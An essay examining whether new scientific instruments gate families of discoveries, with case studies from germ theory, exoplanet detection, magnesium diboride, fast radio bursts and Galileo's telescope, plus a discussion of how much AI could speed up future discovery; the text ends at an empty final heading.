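# Scientific instruments that open whole fields of discovery, and whether AI can speed up the next ones

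## The claim that instruments set the pace of science

A scientific instrument, in the broad sense, is a device or laboratory technique that lets people detect, measure, separate or copy something they otherwise could not. A telescope is an instrument, and so is the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a technique that uses chemicals and heat to copy a chosen stretch of DNA millions of times. Scientists and historians have long argued over how much scientific progress comes from instruments and how much from ideas. The strongest case for instruments is that they set the pace of science, with discoveries arriving only about as fast as new instruments do.

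Testing that claim takes four more terms. A *gating instrument* is one without which nobody could have made a particular group of discoveries. Physicists could not detect gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that Einstein predicted in 1916, until they built the detector LIGO. A *family of discoveries* is the set of separate findings that one instrument made possible; LIGO's includes collisions between black holes and between neutron stars. The *binding constraint* on a field is the one missing thing that, if supplied, would let progress resume with nothing else changed. For gravitational waves in 2010 it was detector sensitivity, since the theory was ready and the waves were already passing through the Earth. A *serial step* is a step that cannot start until the one before it has finished, so adding workers does not shorten the total time. Polishing a telescope mirror is a serial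 step because it cannot start until the cast glass has cooled.

### Tools against ideas

People who argue that instruments set the pace of science usually argue against Thomas Kuhn, who published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962. Kuhn denied that science simply accumulates facts. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions at Fifty*, Rees (2012) summarises Kuhn as saying that what scientists discover depends to a large extent on the questions they ask, which depend partly on their philosophical commitments. In Kuhn's account, scientists work within a field's shared framework, or paradigm, until too many results don't fit it and they switch to a rival, so the turning points in science are changes in how scientists think.

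In spring 1983 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price gave a lecture in Detroit called "Of Sealing Wax and String", which the magazine *Natural History* printed the following January, after his death. According to the Society for the History of Technology, his subject was the unsung geniuses "with brains in their fingertips" who often brought about major breakthroughs. Price was concerned with craft as much as hardware, because somebody had to be able to make the apparatus work.

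In a talk reprinted in part in Rickard's *Tool-driven Scientific Revolutions*, the physicist Freeman Dyson counted seven major concept-driven revolutions in five centuries (those of Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Einstein and Freud, plus quantum mechanics) and about twenty tool-driven ones. In a concept-driven revolution, people find a new explanation for things they already knew, while in a tool-driven one they discover new things that they then have to explain. Dyson's two prime examples of tool-driven revolutions were Galileo's telescope and the use of X-ray diffraction to work out the structure of large biological molecules. He declined to list the others, so readers can't check his count of twenty.

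Dyson also accused Kuhn of generalising from a single case, quantum mechanics. This is unfair, because Kuhn's book relies heavily on Copernicus and on Lavoisier's chemistry, and discusses the discovery of X-rays at some length. Dyson seems to have made a milder claim when he returned to the theme in the journal *Science*, in Dyson (2012), *History of science. Is science mostly driven by ideas or by tools?* Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology* summarises his view as being that tools drive revolutions as much as ideas do, or even more.

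For support, Dyson turned to Peter Galison, a Harvard historian whose *Image and Logic* (1997) follows the machines of particle physics. Jogalekar (2010), in *Microwaves, magnetism and machine grease*, contrasts the many circuits and schematics in Galison's book with Kuhn's book, which is all words. Galison's title refers to two lineages of detector. "Image" refers to cloud chambers and bubble chambers, which produced pictures, and one striking picture could settle a matter. "Logic" refers to electronic counters, which produced counts that physicists used in statistical arguments.

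Galison's work supports this claim less than Dyson suggested, though. *History, Philosophy, and the Central Metaphor* (Galison, 1988) traces the dispute over whether theory or experiment comes first to rival pictures of science. The logical positivists of the 1920s wanted to base all knowledge on observation, while the historians and philosophers who rebelled against them after the Second World War put theory first. Galison rejected both views and argued that theory, experiment and instrument-making each have their own history, and that a break in one need not coincide with a break in another.

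The quantum revolution, Dyson's main example of a revolution driven by concepts, shows how hard it is to sort revolutions into his two categories. Max Planck introduced the quantum in 1900. Part of the background was that the experimenters Lummer, Pringsheim, Rubens and Kurlbaum had measured the radiation from a heated cavity and found that it departed from the accepted formula. In *A Philosopher Looks at Science*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright complains that these four are peripheral characters at best in Kuhn's history of the episode. A historian who started from their apparatus could classify quantum theory as a revolution driven by tools.

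### Krauss's count of 761 discoveries

Each side has plenty of examples, so examples will not settle this. Alexander Krauss, of the London School of Economics and the Spanish National Research Council, has tried counting discoveries instead. *Redefining the scientific method* (Krauss, 2024) covers 761 discoveries, including all 533 that won a Nobel Prize in science (economics included) between 1901 and 2022. The other 228 came from seven general textbooks, each with a list of the hundred greatest scientists and their discoveries. Krauss checked the main publication for each discovery and recorded which methods the discoverers had used.

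The results depend heavily on Krauss's definition of a tool, which includes any sophisticated method or instrument that extends the senses or the mind. The ten tools that Nobel discoverers used most include statistical and mathematical methods as well as spectrometers, centrifuges, lasers and particle accelerators. Statistics appears in 62% of the 761 discoveries.

On that definition, every Nobel discovery used a tool. But only 71% of the 761 discoveries followed the textbook scientific method of combining observation, experiment and a tested hypothesis. Krauss (2026), *Discovery tools*, found that 149 of the 533 Nobel discoveries were themselves new methods or tools, and that each of the ten most productive contributed to at least four later Nobel discoveries. Krauss (2025), *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods*, traced the origins of more than 350 fields and concluded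 that the pace at which new fields open depends mainly on how fast people create new tools.

The finding that every Nobel discovery used a tool relies on a broad definition of "tool". About 6% of the 761 discoveries involved neither observation nor experiment, only a "method or instrument", and Krauss's examples are mathematical: Penrose's proof about black holes, Feynman's diagrams and the Nash equilibrium in game theory. If a proof on paper counts as using a tool, almost every discovery must use one, so the finding is weak evidence for anything. These cases are exceptions if only devices and laboratory techniques count. The study of fields has a similar weakness, because about a quarter of its fields are themselves methods or tools. X-ray crystallography, for instance, could hardly have started before X-ray methods.

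The sample also includes only successes. It leaves out instruments that worked but led to no discoveries, and well-equipped groups that found nothing. Krauss concedes part of this in *Discovery tools*, where he writes that "we only see methods that make it into publications". The same problem affects his case against Kuhn. In *Debunking revolutionary paradigm shifts*, Krauss reports that scientists have abandoned only 1% of the discoveries and have completely abandoned none of the major methods, and he takes this as proof that science accumulates. But recent textbooks list what still stands, so abandoned ideas such as phlogiston and the luminiferous ether were unlikely to appear among the hundred greatest discoveries. Nobel lists can also be used to support Kuhn. Schindler, in *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery*, finds that 53 years of physics prizes fit a basic premise of Kuhn's account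 of discovery.

Krauss himself provides the closest thing to a control group. In *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026) trained a classifier to identify papers whose main contribution is a new method, and ran it on more than 3 million articles from 1980 to 2019. The share of such papers doubled, from about 20% to 40%. Among the most-cited 1% of papers, the share rose fastest between 1988 and 1991, by 3.42 percentage points a year, compared with 0.11 before. They attribute the change to cheap computers, data-heavy research and borrowing between disciplines.

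They also found that methods papers make up between 30% and 50% of the total at every level of citation, from the top 1% to the bottom 1%. They read this as a sign that methods matter everywhere in science, but it also suggests that a new method isn't what distinguishes highly cited papers from rarely cited ones. Their category includes algorithms and software, so the findings are weaker evidence about instruments in particular. If instruments set the pace of science, we would expect discovery to have sped up while the share of methods papers doubled, but they did not measure whether it did.

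Krauss calls sophisticated methods and instruments a necessary condition for discovery in contemporary science. The most important objection is that, even if that is right, a necessary condition doesn't always set the pace. Electricity and salaries are also necessary for most discoveries, but nobody thinks the pace of discovery follows the supply of electricity. To say that the lack of an instrument held a field back, one has to show that everything else the field needed was already in place.

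LIGO fits the claim. In *Discovery tools*, Krauss writes that no detector was sensitive enough to find gravitational waves until physicists built one that could register a change in length of one ten-thousandth the width of a proton. The discovery came in 2015, the year that detector started observing. The double helix is a less clear case. James Watson and Francis Crick needed X-ray diffraction, since they relied on Rosalind Franklin's X-ray images in 1953. But Max von Laue had discovered X-ray diffraction in 1912, so the lack of the basic technique does not explain the roughly forty-year delay.

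Krauss's reply is about timing. *Predictable serendipity* (2026) examines discoveries attributed to luck. Discoverers reported a moment of chance in about one in six of the major discoveries, but Krauss argues that these came shortly after a new tool appeared and that other researchers with the same tool could have made them. The publisher's description of Krauss's *The Engine of Scientific Discovery* (2026) extends the point to discoveries in general, stating that most now come within a few years of the tool they needed.

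This is the right kind of evidence. If a question has stood open for decades and is answered within three years of a new instrument, the instrument was probably what the field lacked. But Krauss starts from the discovery and works back to the tool, so the length of the gap depends on which tool he chooses. One of his examples is the discharge tube with which Wilhelm Röntgen found X-rays in 1895. Physicists had owned discharge tubes since the 1850s, but Philipp Lenard's improved version, which Röntgen had been trying out, was only a few years old. The gap is therefore about forty years if measured from the first tube, but only a few years if measured from Lenard's. A convincing test would start with a full list of instruments, including those that led to nothing, and record what people found with each one and how soon. Until someone does that, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that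 instruments have often been what a field lacked. Whether one is missing now has to be settled field by field.

### What hangs on it

The question has become practical because some forecasters expect AI to deliver a century of scientific progress in a decade. Abundant machine thinking could do that if science mostly lacks ideas, but faster thinking alone will not be enough if whole families of discoveries are waiting for instruments that come slowly and one after another. There is some evidence that instruments do come one after another. Krauss finds that most of the ten great tools in *Discovery tools* began with somebody running into the limits of an earlier one. Theodor Svedberg built the ultracentrifuge in 1924 to get past the limits of the ultramicroscope, and his student Arne Tiselius developed electrophoresis in 1930 to get past those of the ultracentrifuge.

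Suppose a family of discoveries needs three instruments in succession, and each takes ten years, four of them spent on thinking. If AI made the thinking instantaneous, the total would fall from thirty years to eighteen. To fit a century of discoveries into a decade, the work AI cannot speed up would have to take no more than a tenth of the original time.

Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, thinks AI is nowhere near speeding up biomedicine, because the field's bottlenecks are physical, institutional and human. Winning a grant alone takes 12 to 18 months. Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind, in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, sees AI as itself the newest instrument and points to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold has spared biologists a great deal of measuring, but it learned from structures that other people had measured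 with instruments over decades. Krauss and colleagues, whose data stop in 2019, leave open whether AI will bring a surge of new methods or just more papers.

Anyone judging a particular field therefore has a series of questions to answer in order, because a wrong answer to an early one makes the later ones pointless.

1. Is the field waiting for an instrument at all, or for an idea?
2. If it is an instrument, which ingredients already exist and which are missing?
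3. Which part of the instrument limits the performance of the whole?
4. How many obstacles remain that people can only tackle one after another?
5. How long will it take to design the instrument, build it, get measurements from it that people trust, and bring it into routine use by people who did not build it?
6. How much of the work depends on skill that nobody has written down?
7. Could hardware that already exists do the job?
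8. Which of these stages can AI shorten, and how much of the total wait do they make up?

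## Telling whether a field is waiting for an instrument or for an idea

When a question stays open for decades, either nobody could detect the answer or nobody looked for it in the right way. Four signs suggest that the field lacked an instrument:

1. People had already asked the question and tried to answer it.
2. The signal was too small or too faint for any existing device.
3. Several people made the discoveries soon after a new device appeared.
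4. Those people were the ones who had the device.

If researchers had tried and failed to make a discovery, they were already interested in it, and if the signal was below their instruments' limit of detection, trying harder would not have helped. If several discoveries quickly followed a new device, the field probably already had everything else it needed. If only the device's owners made those discoveries, a new idea spreading through the whole field is a poor explanation for them.

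Someone judging a field today has only half of this evidence, because the discoveries haven't happened yet. A numerical comparison between the signal and the detection limit therefore matters most. Averaging repeated measurements reduces random error, so it can reveal a signal slightly below the limit, but cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many measurements.

Cases are hard to judge when the instrument seems to have existed long before the discovery. Inadequate equipment partly explains the delay in some of them, even though they all appear to have lacked only an idea.

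### From Leeuwenhoek's bacteria to germ theory

In 1676 Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, a draper in Delft, described living creatures in water he had steeped with pepper. He compared their size with a grain of sand, and from this Lane estimates in *The unseen world* (2015) that the smallest were under 3 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) long, which makes them bacteria. Two centuries passed before Robert Koch showed that a bacterium causes anthrax. The historian David Wootton argued in *Bad Medicine* (2006, reviewed by Steven Shapin in the London Review of Books) that germ theory should have followed soon after the microscope, and that doctors missed it because they deferred to tradition.

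Wootton has a point about the seventeenth century. According to Gavi's *Book Review* of Thomas Levenson's history of germ theory, London's learned men took Leeuwenhoek's creatures seriously but didn't connect them with the plague that had struck the city about a decade earlier. They already blamed epidemics on miasma, or foul air. Levenson told Lanese, in *'Vaccine rejection is as old as vaccines themselves'*, that this theory "was not terrible", since it accounted for the spread of disease and later encouraged useful hygiene.

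But hardly anyone else had the instrument. The botanist Nehemiah Grew tried to repeat Leeuwenhoek's observations for the Royal Society and failed, and Robert Hooke succeeded only on his third attempt. Leeuwenhoek refused all his life to describe his methods. Later microscopists preferred instruments with two lenses, which were easier to use but gave a less clear image. Brian Ford photographed Leeuwenhoek's own specimens through one of Leeuwenhoek's surviving microscopes, which resolved details smaller than a micrometre. So the microscope of the 1670s could show bacteria, but almost nobody had one that good for about 150 years.

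By the middle of the nineteenth century people had the idea as well. The encyclopedia entry *Koch, Heinrich Hermann Robert* describes a well-known essay in which Jakob Henle, later one of Koch's teachers, argued that contagious agents are alive. In 1854 Filippo Pacini identified a comma-shaped bacterium as the cause of cholera, and *Lessons from cholera & Vibrio cholerae* partly attributes the neglect of his work to the belief in miasma. Pacini's microscope was good enough to see the bacterium. But a sick person's gut contains many kinds of bacteria, and finding one there doesn't prove that it causes the disease. Somebody had to separate it from the rest and grow it alone. *Vibrio cholerae*, a review of research on the bacterium, recounts how Koch did this thirty years later on solid surfaces, first sliced potato and then agar jelly.

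Tuberculosis is the clearest case of a field that lacked equipment. Ernst Abbe had worked on better microscopes at Zeiss since the 1860s, according to *A Short History of Plant Light Microscopy*, but lenses alone were not enough. In *The etiology of tuberculosis* (1882), Koch reports that he first tried the known staining methods and failed, as others had. He then soaked his specimens in alkaline methylene blue for most of a day and rinsed them with a brown dye. The tissue and nearly all other bacteria turned brown, while the tubercle bacilli stayed blue. Without such a stain, he wrote, they "would elude the most attentive observer". He grew the bacilli on solidified blood serum, where colonies became visible to the naked eye only in the second week, and then used them to give animals the disease.

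Tuberculosis shows all four signs. People had looked for the cause but could not see it, and discoveries followed quickly among those who had the new techniques. Koch grew the cholera bacterium within two years, and in 1884 his assistants Friedrich Loeffler and Georg Gaffky grew those of diphtheria and typhoid. Wootton is still right that hardly anyone in the 1670s asked whether the little animals caused disease, but anyone who did would have lacked the stains and cultures to find out.

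### Giant planets close to their stars

A planet tugs its star back and forth, and the star's light shifts slightly in wavelength as the star moves toward and away from us. Cosmic Reflections' *Otto Struve & Exoplanets, 1952* reprints the 1952 proposal in which the astronomer Otto Struve suggested using this effect to look for giant planets very close to their stars. Astronomers ignored him. In 1995 Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz announced such a planet around 51 Pegasi, the first known around a Sun-like star. Cosmic Reflections quotes the astronomer Joshua Winn, who thinks somebody could probably have found it in the early 1960s, and surely in the 1980s.

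It is possible to check this. Walker (2008), in *The First High-Precision Radial Velocity Search for Extra-Solar Planets*, gives a formula for the swing in the star's velocity. For a circular orbit seen edge-on, it is approximately

v ≈ 30 m / √(M r) metres per second,

where m is the planet's mass in Jupiters, M the star's mass in Suns, and r the planet's distance from the star as a multiple of the Earth's distance from the Sun.

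| Planet | Swing in the star's velocity, either way | Time per orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Jupiter | 13 m/s | 12 years |
| 51 Pegasi's planet | about 59 m/s | 4.2 days |
| Struve's imagined planet, of Jupiter's mass | about 210 m/s | about 1 day |
| The same with ten times Jupiter's mass | about 2,100 m/s | about 1 day |

Winn's date of the early 1960s looks too early. Struve thought the best spectrographs of 1952 might just detect a velocity of 200 m/s, but Walker puts the typical error of good photographic measurements at about 1,000 m/s even in the early 1970s. An astronomer would have needed several hundred photographs of 51 Pegasi to detect its planet clearly using Struve's figure, and more than ten thousand using Walker's. Both estimates assume that the errors were purely random and that the astronomer already knew which star to observe, though only about one Sun-like star in a hundred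 has a planet of this kind.

The improvement came from better calibration. Astronomers measured a star's velocity by comparing its spectrum with reference lines from a lamp, and a slight error in pointing the telescope shifted the star's spectrum relative to those lines. *Detection Limits from the McDonald Observatory Planet Search Program* credits Griffin and Griffin with showing in 1973 that this calibration, not the spectrographs, limited precision. Bruce Campbell and Gordon Walker solved the problem by passing the starlight through a cell of hydrogen fluoride gas. The gas added its own lines to the star's spectrum, so a pointing error shifted both equally. The gas was toxic and corrosive, and they had to heat the cell to 100°C. With electronic detectors in place of photographic plates, they reached a precision of 10 to 15 m/s, according to *Exoplanet Detection Methods* (2012).

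So a planet like 51 Pegasi's was detectable from 1980. But Campbell and Walker expected other planetary systems to resemble ours, with giant planets on orbits lasting years. The committees that allocated telescope time expected the same, and usually gave them three or four pairs of nights a year. Walker concedes that with so few observations they had little chance of detecting a planet with an orbit of a few days. They also followed only 23 ordinary stars, so the odds were about four to one against any of them having such a planet. Following more stars would have needed more telescope time or a better cell, since the hydrogen fluoride lines covered only a narrow band of the spectrum.

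So astronomers mostly lacked an instrument until about 1980, and for the next fifteen years they mostly lacked the right expectation and the telescope time it would have brought. Struve's other suggestion is a stronger case for Winn. Struve calculated that a close planet crossing in front of its star would dim the star by about 2%, which photoelectric detectors of his day could already measure, but astronomers didn't see this happen until 1999. The obstacle was that only about one star in a thousand has a close giant planet in the right alignment, and the detectors of the 1950s measured stars one at a time.

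### Magnesium diboride

Superconductors carry electric current without resistance below a certain temperature. From the 1950s to the 1970s, groups worldwide looked for metallic compounds in which that temperature was as high as possible, but the highest they found was 23 kelvin (23 degrees above absolute zero). On 10 January 2001, Jun Akimitsu announced that his group had found superconductivity at nearly 40 kelvin in magnesium diboride, a compound chemists had known since the early 1950s, according to *Review of superconducting properties of MgB2* (2001). Physics Today (2001) noted that the powder was available off the shelf for less than $2 a gram.

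Canfield and Crabtree (2003), in *Magnesium Diboride*, explain why nobody had tried it. In the standard theory of superconductivity, the transition temperature T depends on three properties of the material:

T ∝ ω exp(−1/NV),

where ω is the frequency at which the atoms vibrate, N measures how many electrons can take part, and V is the strength with which the vibrations pair the electrons up. V was hard to predict, so people concentrated on the other two, and a large N pointed to transition metals such as niobium. Magnesium isn't one. *Chemistry and High Temperature Superconductivity* (2010) records that chemists explored the transition-metal diborides extensively and thought the magnesium version uninteresting. It does have a low N, and its transition temperature is high because V is unusually large for certain vibrations of the boron atoms. Even Akimitsu's group wasn't aiming at it. They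 were exploring mixtures of magnesium and boron with titanium, a transition metal, and the superconductor turned out to be the part without titanium.

Canfield and Crabtree attribute the forty-year delay partly to the difficulty of making magnesium diboride by the usual methods, since magnesium evaporates easily and the compound breaks down instead of melting. This can't be the main reason, because the powder was on sale and a simple magnetic or electrical test doesn't need a large crystal. In *Superconductivity of magnesium diboride* (2015), Bud'ko and Canfield mention that chemists had even made single crystals decades earlier, and conjecture that nobody tested the material because it didn't fit the preconception of a high-temperature superconductor.

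This case still counts as one in which the field didn't need a new instrument. Laboratories that could detect superconductivity at 23 kelvin in the 1970s could have detected it at 40 kelvin, which is easier to reach. The speed of the later work supports this, with more than 260 studies of the compound appearing by the end of July 2001. Laboratories joined in as soon as the discovery was announced because they already had the equipment they needed, although a burst of results usually suggests a new device.

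### Fast radio bursts

Fast radio bursts are flashes of radio waves from distant galaxies, each lasting a few thousandths of a second. Duncan Lorimer and his colleagues announced the first in *A bright millisecond radio burst of extragalactic origin* (2007), after finding it in recordings that the Parkes telescope in Australia had made on 24 July 2001. The telescope was plainly good enough to detect the burst, which was so bright that it overloaded the electronics. The software had discarded part of the signal as interference.

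People had also asked the question. Lorimer, McLaughlin and Bailes (2024), in *The discovery and significance of fast radio bursts*, list attempts to find radio pulses from other galaxies going back to 1973. Astronomers reported pulses from the galaxy M87 in 1980, but nobody ever detected them again.

Such a search has to undo a distortion. Electrons in space delay low frequencies more than high ones, by

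delay ≈ 4,150 seconds × DM × (1/f₁² − 1/f₂²),

where f₁ and f₂ are the lower and higher frequencies in megahertz and DM, the dispersion measure, counts the electrons along the way. For the Lorimer burst DM was 375, about ten times what our own galaxy would produce in that direction, so the burst swept across the receiver's band in roughly 0.4 seconds. A program has to try many values of DM, realign the frequencies for each and look for a spike. Pulsar astronomers had mostly stopped looking for single pulses in the 1970s, because adding up many regular pulses is a far more sensitive way to find a pulsar. It is useless for something that flashes once. Maura McLaughlin and Jim Cordes published a single-pulse method in 2003. Ash Narkevic, an undergraduate, then went through the old Parkes data with it, at a time when a desktop computer could do the processing in a few months.

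Cheap computing and telescope time were therefore both part of what had been missing. A few thousand bursts reach the Earth each day, but a survey like the one at Parkes watches only about a hundred-thousandth of the sky, so it should catch roughly one a month. Short searches in the 1970s would probably have found nothing even with perfect software. By the 1990s, telescope time was no longer the obstacle. *Four New Fast Radio Bursts Discovered in the Parkes 70-cm Pulsar Survey* (Crawford, Hisano and colleagues, 2022) reports four bursts in recordings almost a decade older than Lorimer's. *A new fast radio burst in the datasets containing the Lorimer burst* (Zhang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2019) reports another in the same data that Narkevic had searched. For at least the last decade before 2007, astronomers had recordings of these bursts but weren't looking for them.

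### Hindsight, and instruments that share a name

The four-sign test is easy to misuse, because whoever applies it to the past already knows the answer. Wootton finds forerunners of germ theory in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, but he knew which old speculations to look for. Shapin objects that assigning credit and blame is a poor way to understand the past in its own terms. Ideas that later proved right had to compete with others that looked just as good. Astronomers who doubted planet-hunters in the 1980s remembered the planets that Peter van de Kamp had reported around Barnard's Star. Walker recounts that jumps in data from van de Kamp's telescope coincided with the dates when staff had removed its main lens for cleaning.

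An equally easy mistake is to treat an improved instrument as the old one because the name hasn't changed. The microscope of 1677 was a single tiny lens that one man could use well; by 1882, microscopists also had dyes and culture methods. The spectrograph of 1980 was roughly a hundred times as precise as the 1970 one. The opposite mistake is to excuse every delay by pointing to an improvement made in the meantime. Laboratory equipment got much better between 1953 and 2001, but the magnesium diboride measurement didn't require the improvements. In each case, the question is whether the older version could have made that particular measurement.

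### Discoveries without new hardware

Where a field lacked ideas or attention, plentiful reasoning can yield discoveries with equipment that people already own, even if the reasoning isn't brilliant. An AI trained on the superconductivity papers of the 1980s would probably have absorbed their preference for transition metals. It would have helped more by making unpromising candidates easy to consider, so that someone eventually cooled the magnesium diboride powder already on the shelf.

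Archives are the most direct opportunity because the measurements already exist. Space Daily's *An AI searched nearly 100 million old Hubble images* (2026) describes a system, AnomalyMatch, that searched 99.6 million image cutouts in about two and a half days. It found about 1,300 unusual objects, more than 800 of them new to the scientific literature. Space Daily's *Radio telescopes have accumulated petabytes of observations originally used to map galaxies* (2026) reports that astronomers reprocessed 1.4 years of recordings from the European radio telescope LOFAR and found eight faint bursts from small stars that conventional images had missed. One burst may come from a star's magnetic interaction with a planet, but this is unconfirmed. Chandra X-ray Observatory's *Unearthing the Hidden Universe* (2026) reports similar finds from 27 years of the orbiting telescope's X-ray data and stresses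 that researchers still check every result.

That checking can take longer than the search. The Lorimer burst was the only one of its kind for several years. *Fast Radio Bursts* (2019) recounts that in 2011 astronomers found signals in the Parkes archive that looked much like it but came from somewhere on the ground. They later traced these signals to a microwave oven at the observatory. Most of the doubt about the burst remained until 2013, when a new survey at Parkes found more. A thorough search of the older recordings might have provided some of that evidence years sooner, since they already contained the bursts that Zhang and Crawford eventually found. But those bursts were all recorded at Parkes, the telescope under suspicion, so a sceptic would still have wanted to see one detected by a telescope elsewhere.

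## Applying the test to Galileo's telescope, 1609 to 1611

The telescope also changed a great deal while keeping its name. The first ones, which appeared in the Netherlands in 1608, magnified about three times. Galileo Galilei, then professor of mathematics at Padua, discovered Jupiter's moons in January 1610 with one that magnified about twenty times. Whether astronomers had been waiting for the telescope depends on what each version could show.

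### From three-power to twenty-power

In late September 1608 the spectacle-maker Hans Lipperhey travelled from Middelburg to The Hague to demonstrate a tube that made distant things look close. It had a weak convex lens at the far end (the objective) and a strong concave lens next to the eye (the eyepiece). He asked for a patent, but two other men soon claimed the same invention. According to Museo Galileo's *News about Early Spyglasses* (2008), the Dutch government refused the patent in December because the device was too easy to make.

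The news reached Galileo's friend Paolo Sarpi in Venice by November. In *The origins of the telescope* (2010), edited by van Helden, Dupré and colleagues, the historian Albert Van Helden explains that Galileo did nothing until the following summer because Italian scholars expected such a device to use a large mirror and had heard too many tales of optical marvels. Galileo then built a spyglass in a day. He always maintained that he had heard only that the device existed and had worked out the rest himself. Mario Biagioli, in the same volume, doubts this because a letter of 21 July 1609 shows that a foreign spyglass had already reached Venice, where Sarpi lived.

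In *The Sidereal Messenger*, published in March 1610, Galileo writes that his first telescope made objects look three times closer and his second enlarged their area more than sixty times, which means a magnification of about eight. He presented this second telescope to the Venetian Senate in late August 1609, and the senators doubled his salary, according to Scientific American's *400 years ago, Galileo's telescope was ready for prime time* (2009). In October he seems to have shown the Grand Duke of Tuscany the Moon magnified about ten times, and by the end of November he had reached a magnification of twenty.

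The arithmetic is simple. A lens's focal length is the distance at which it brings parallel light to a point, and a weaker lens has a longer one. If F is the focal length of the objective and f that of the eyepiece (ignoring the minus sign that a concave lens carries), then

magnification = F / f, and length of telescope = F − f.

| Telescope | F | f | Magnification | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
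| Spyglass seen in Naples, August 1609 | 54 cm | 18 cm | 3 | 36 cm |
| Galileo's, late August 1609 | 80 cm | 10 cm | 8 | 70 cm |
| Galileo's, late 1609 or early 1610 | 98 cm | 4.75 cm | 21 | 93 cm |

The first two rows are Van Helden's reconstructions. The third uses measurements from IMSS's *Galileo's telescope* (2008) of a telescope that survives in Florence. *History of Telescopes and Binoculars* (Greivenkamp and Steed, 2017) gives that telescope's actual length as 92.7 cm, close to the formula's result.

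Most of the sevenfold gain came from stronger eyepieces, which spectacle-makers already sold to short-sighted customers. But a strong eyepiece enlarges every fault in the objective, and nobody sold objectives that were both weak enough and accurate enough, so Galileo had to make his own. On a letter dated 24 November 1609, he wrote a shopping list that includes artillery balls, an organ pipe, pieces of mirror, pitch, felt and polishing powder. The balls were for grinding concave lenses, and hollow iron or stone forms were for convex ones. By his own account he made 60 or 100 objectives, and Van Helden notes that only a handful were good enough to show what he had discovered.

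Twenty-power magnification was not enough by itself. Galileo drew the Moon at that magnification from 30 November to the middle of December. Jupiter was then at its closest and brightest, yet he recorded nothing about it until 7 January. Van Helden infers that the November lens was too poor for planets and that Galileo finished a better one around New Year. In a letter of 7 January, Galileo recommended covering part of the objective, leaving an oval opening, which suggests that he had been struggling with a misshapen lens. It is still possible that he recorded nothing about Jupiter because he was busy with the Moon.

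### How much detail Galileo could see

Light spreads slightly as it passes through any opening, so even a perfect lens turns a point into a small disc. The smallest angle it can separate is roughly

θ ≈ 1.22 λ / D radians,

where λ is the wavelength of the light and D the width of the opening. For green light and the 15 mm opening of the surviving telescope, this gives 9 arcseconds. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. The Moon is about 1,800 arcseconds across, and the unaided eye can separate points about 60 apart.) Zik, Hon and Manulis (2020), in *Did Simon Marius observe Jupiter's satellites on January 8, 1610?*, observed with a replica that resolved 8.6 arcseconds.

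Galileo himself did less well. *Learning from Galileo's errors* (Bernieri, 2012) compared his 65 published observations of Jupiter with positions calculated by planetarium software. Galileo could separate two moons only if they were at least about 20 arcseconds apart. On 7 January 1610, Io and Europa were 9 arcseconds apart, and he drew them as one star.

Bernieri suspects faults in the lenses and perhaps Galileo's recurring eye disease. Colour blurring could account for most of it. A simple lens bends blue light more than red, so the two focus at different distances. The resulting blur is roughly D / (2VF) radians, where V is about 60 for ordinary glass. For the surviving telescope that is 26 arcseconds, or somewhat less in practice because the eye is not very sensitive to extreme reds and blues. Museo Galileo's *Replicating Galileo's Observations* (2008) reports that colour blurring severely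 limited the detail visible through another replica.

The blur shrinks as F grows and as D shrinks, which is why a weak objective and a small opening both helped. Covering the rim also hid the part of the glass that was hardest to shape. Christoph Clavius, the senior mathematician at the Jesuits' Roman College, asked Galileo why he made his objectives so large and then covered most of them. Galileo replied that a large surface was easier to keep in the proper shape. A 15 mm opening over a 37 mm lens admits only about a sixth of the light, but the Moon and Jupiter are bright enough to be seen well through it.

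Scholars disagree about how much theory guided Galileo. Bernieri writes that Galileo did not know the laws of optics. Zik and Hon (2013), in *Galileo knowledge of optics and the functioning of the telescope revised*, credit him with more understanding. They note that he matched the size of the opening to the telescope, using 16 mm for the 21-power and 26 mm for the 14-power. Trial and error could have led him to the same sizes.

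### What a three-power spyglass would have missed

| Discovery | First observed with a telescope | Through a three-power spyglass |
|---|---|---|
| Stars too faint for the eye | By October 1608, in The Hague | The brighter ones |
| Mountains on the Moon | Galileo, autumn 1609 | Only the largest features |
| Jupiter's moons | Galileo, 7 to 13 January 1610 | At most one of the four |
| Saturn's odd shape (later explained by its ring) | Galileo, summer 1610 | No |
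| Phases of Venus | Galileo, late 1610 | No |
| Sunspots | Thomas Harriot, December 1610 | Large ones |

The entries for Venus and Saturn follow from their apparent size. Venus is about 24 arcseconds across when half its disc is lit. A three-power spyglass enlarges that to 72 arcseconds, barely more than the smallest gap the eye can detect, so Venus would still look like a point. Through a twenty-power telescope, it looks about a quarter as wide as the Moon does to the naked eye.

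Jupiter's moons are a more complicated case, because they are neither especially faint nor especially close to the planet. Zik and colleagues put their brightness in January 1610 at magnitudes 4.8 to 6, just bright enough to see with the naked eye under a dark sky. The outermost, Callisto, can be 600 arcseconds from Jupiter. Glare hides them, since Jupiter is more than a thousand times as bright as any of them. Bernieri found that Galileo usually lost a moon when it came within about 50 arcseconds of the planet's edge. At twenty-power, that distance looks like 1,000 arcseconds. If the glare arose mainly in Galileo's eye, it would have covered about the same apparent angle at three-power and hidden everything within about 330 arcseconds of Jupiter. Io, Europa and Ganymede never get that far out. Callisto does, but it would have looked like a single faint star beside Jupiter on some nights,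 which would hardly have attracted attention. This is only a rough estimate, and modern binoculars show all four moons at seven-power because their lenses are much cleaner.

Even with the better telescope, Galileo needed a week to work out that Jupiter had four moons. On 7 January he took them for three fixed stars. On the 8th he found all three west of Jupiter, in a very different arrangement, and missed the fourth because it lay outside his field of view, which was only about half as wide as the Moon. The 9th was cloudy. By the 11th he had concluded that three bodies were travelling with the planet, and on the 13th, after mounting the telescope more firmly, he counted four.

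Galileo warned his readers that a telescope magnifying less than twenty times would not show them what he had seen. He was exaggerating, since Van Helden calculates that Galileo observed Venus at about fifteen times magnification in December 1610. Sunspots needed even less magnification. Johannes Kepler, the imperial mathematician in Prague, had seen one in 1607 in an image of the Sun projected through a small hole, but mistook it for Mercury.

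### How the doubters came round

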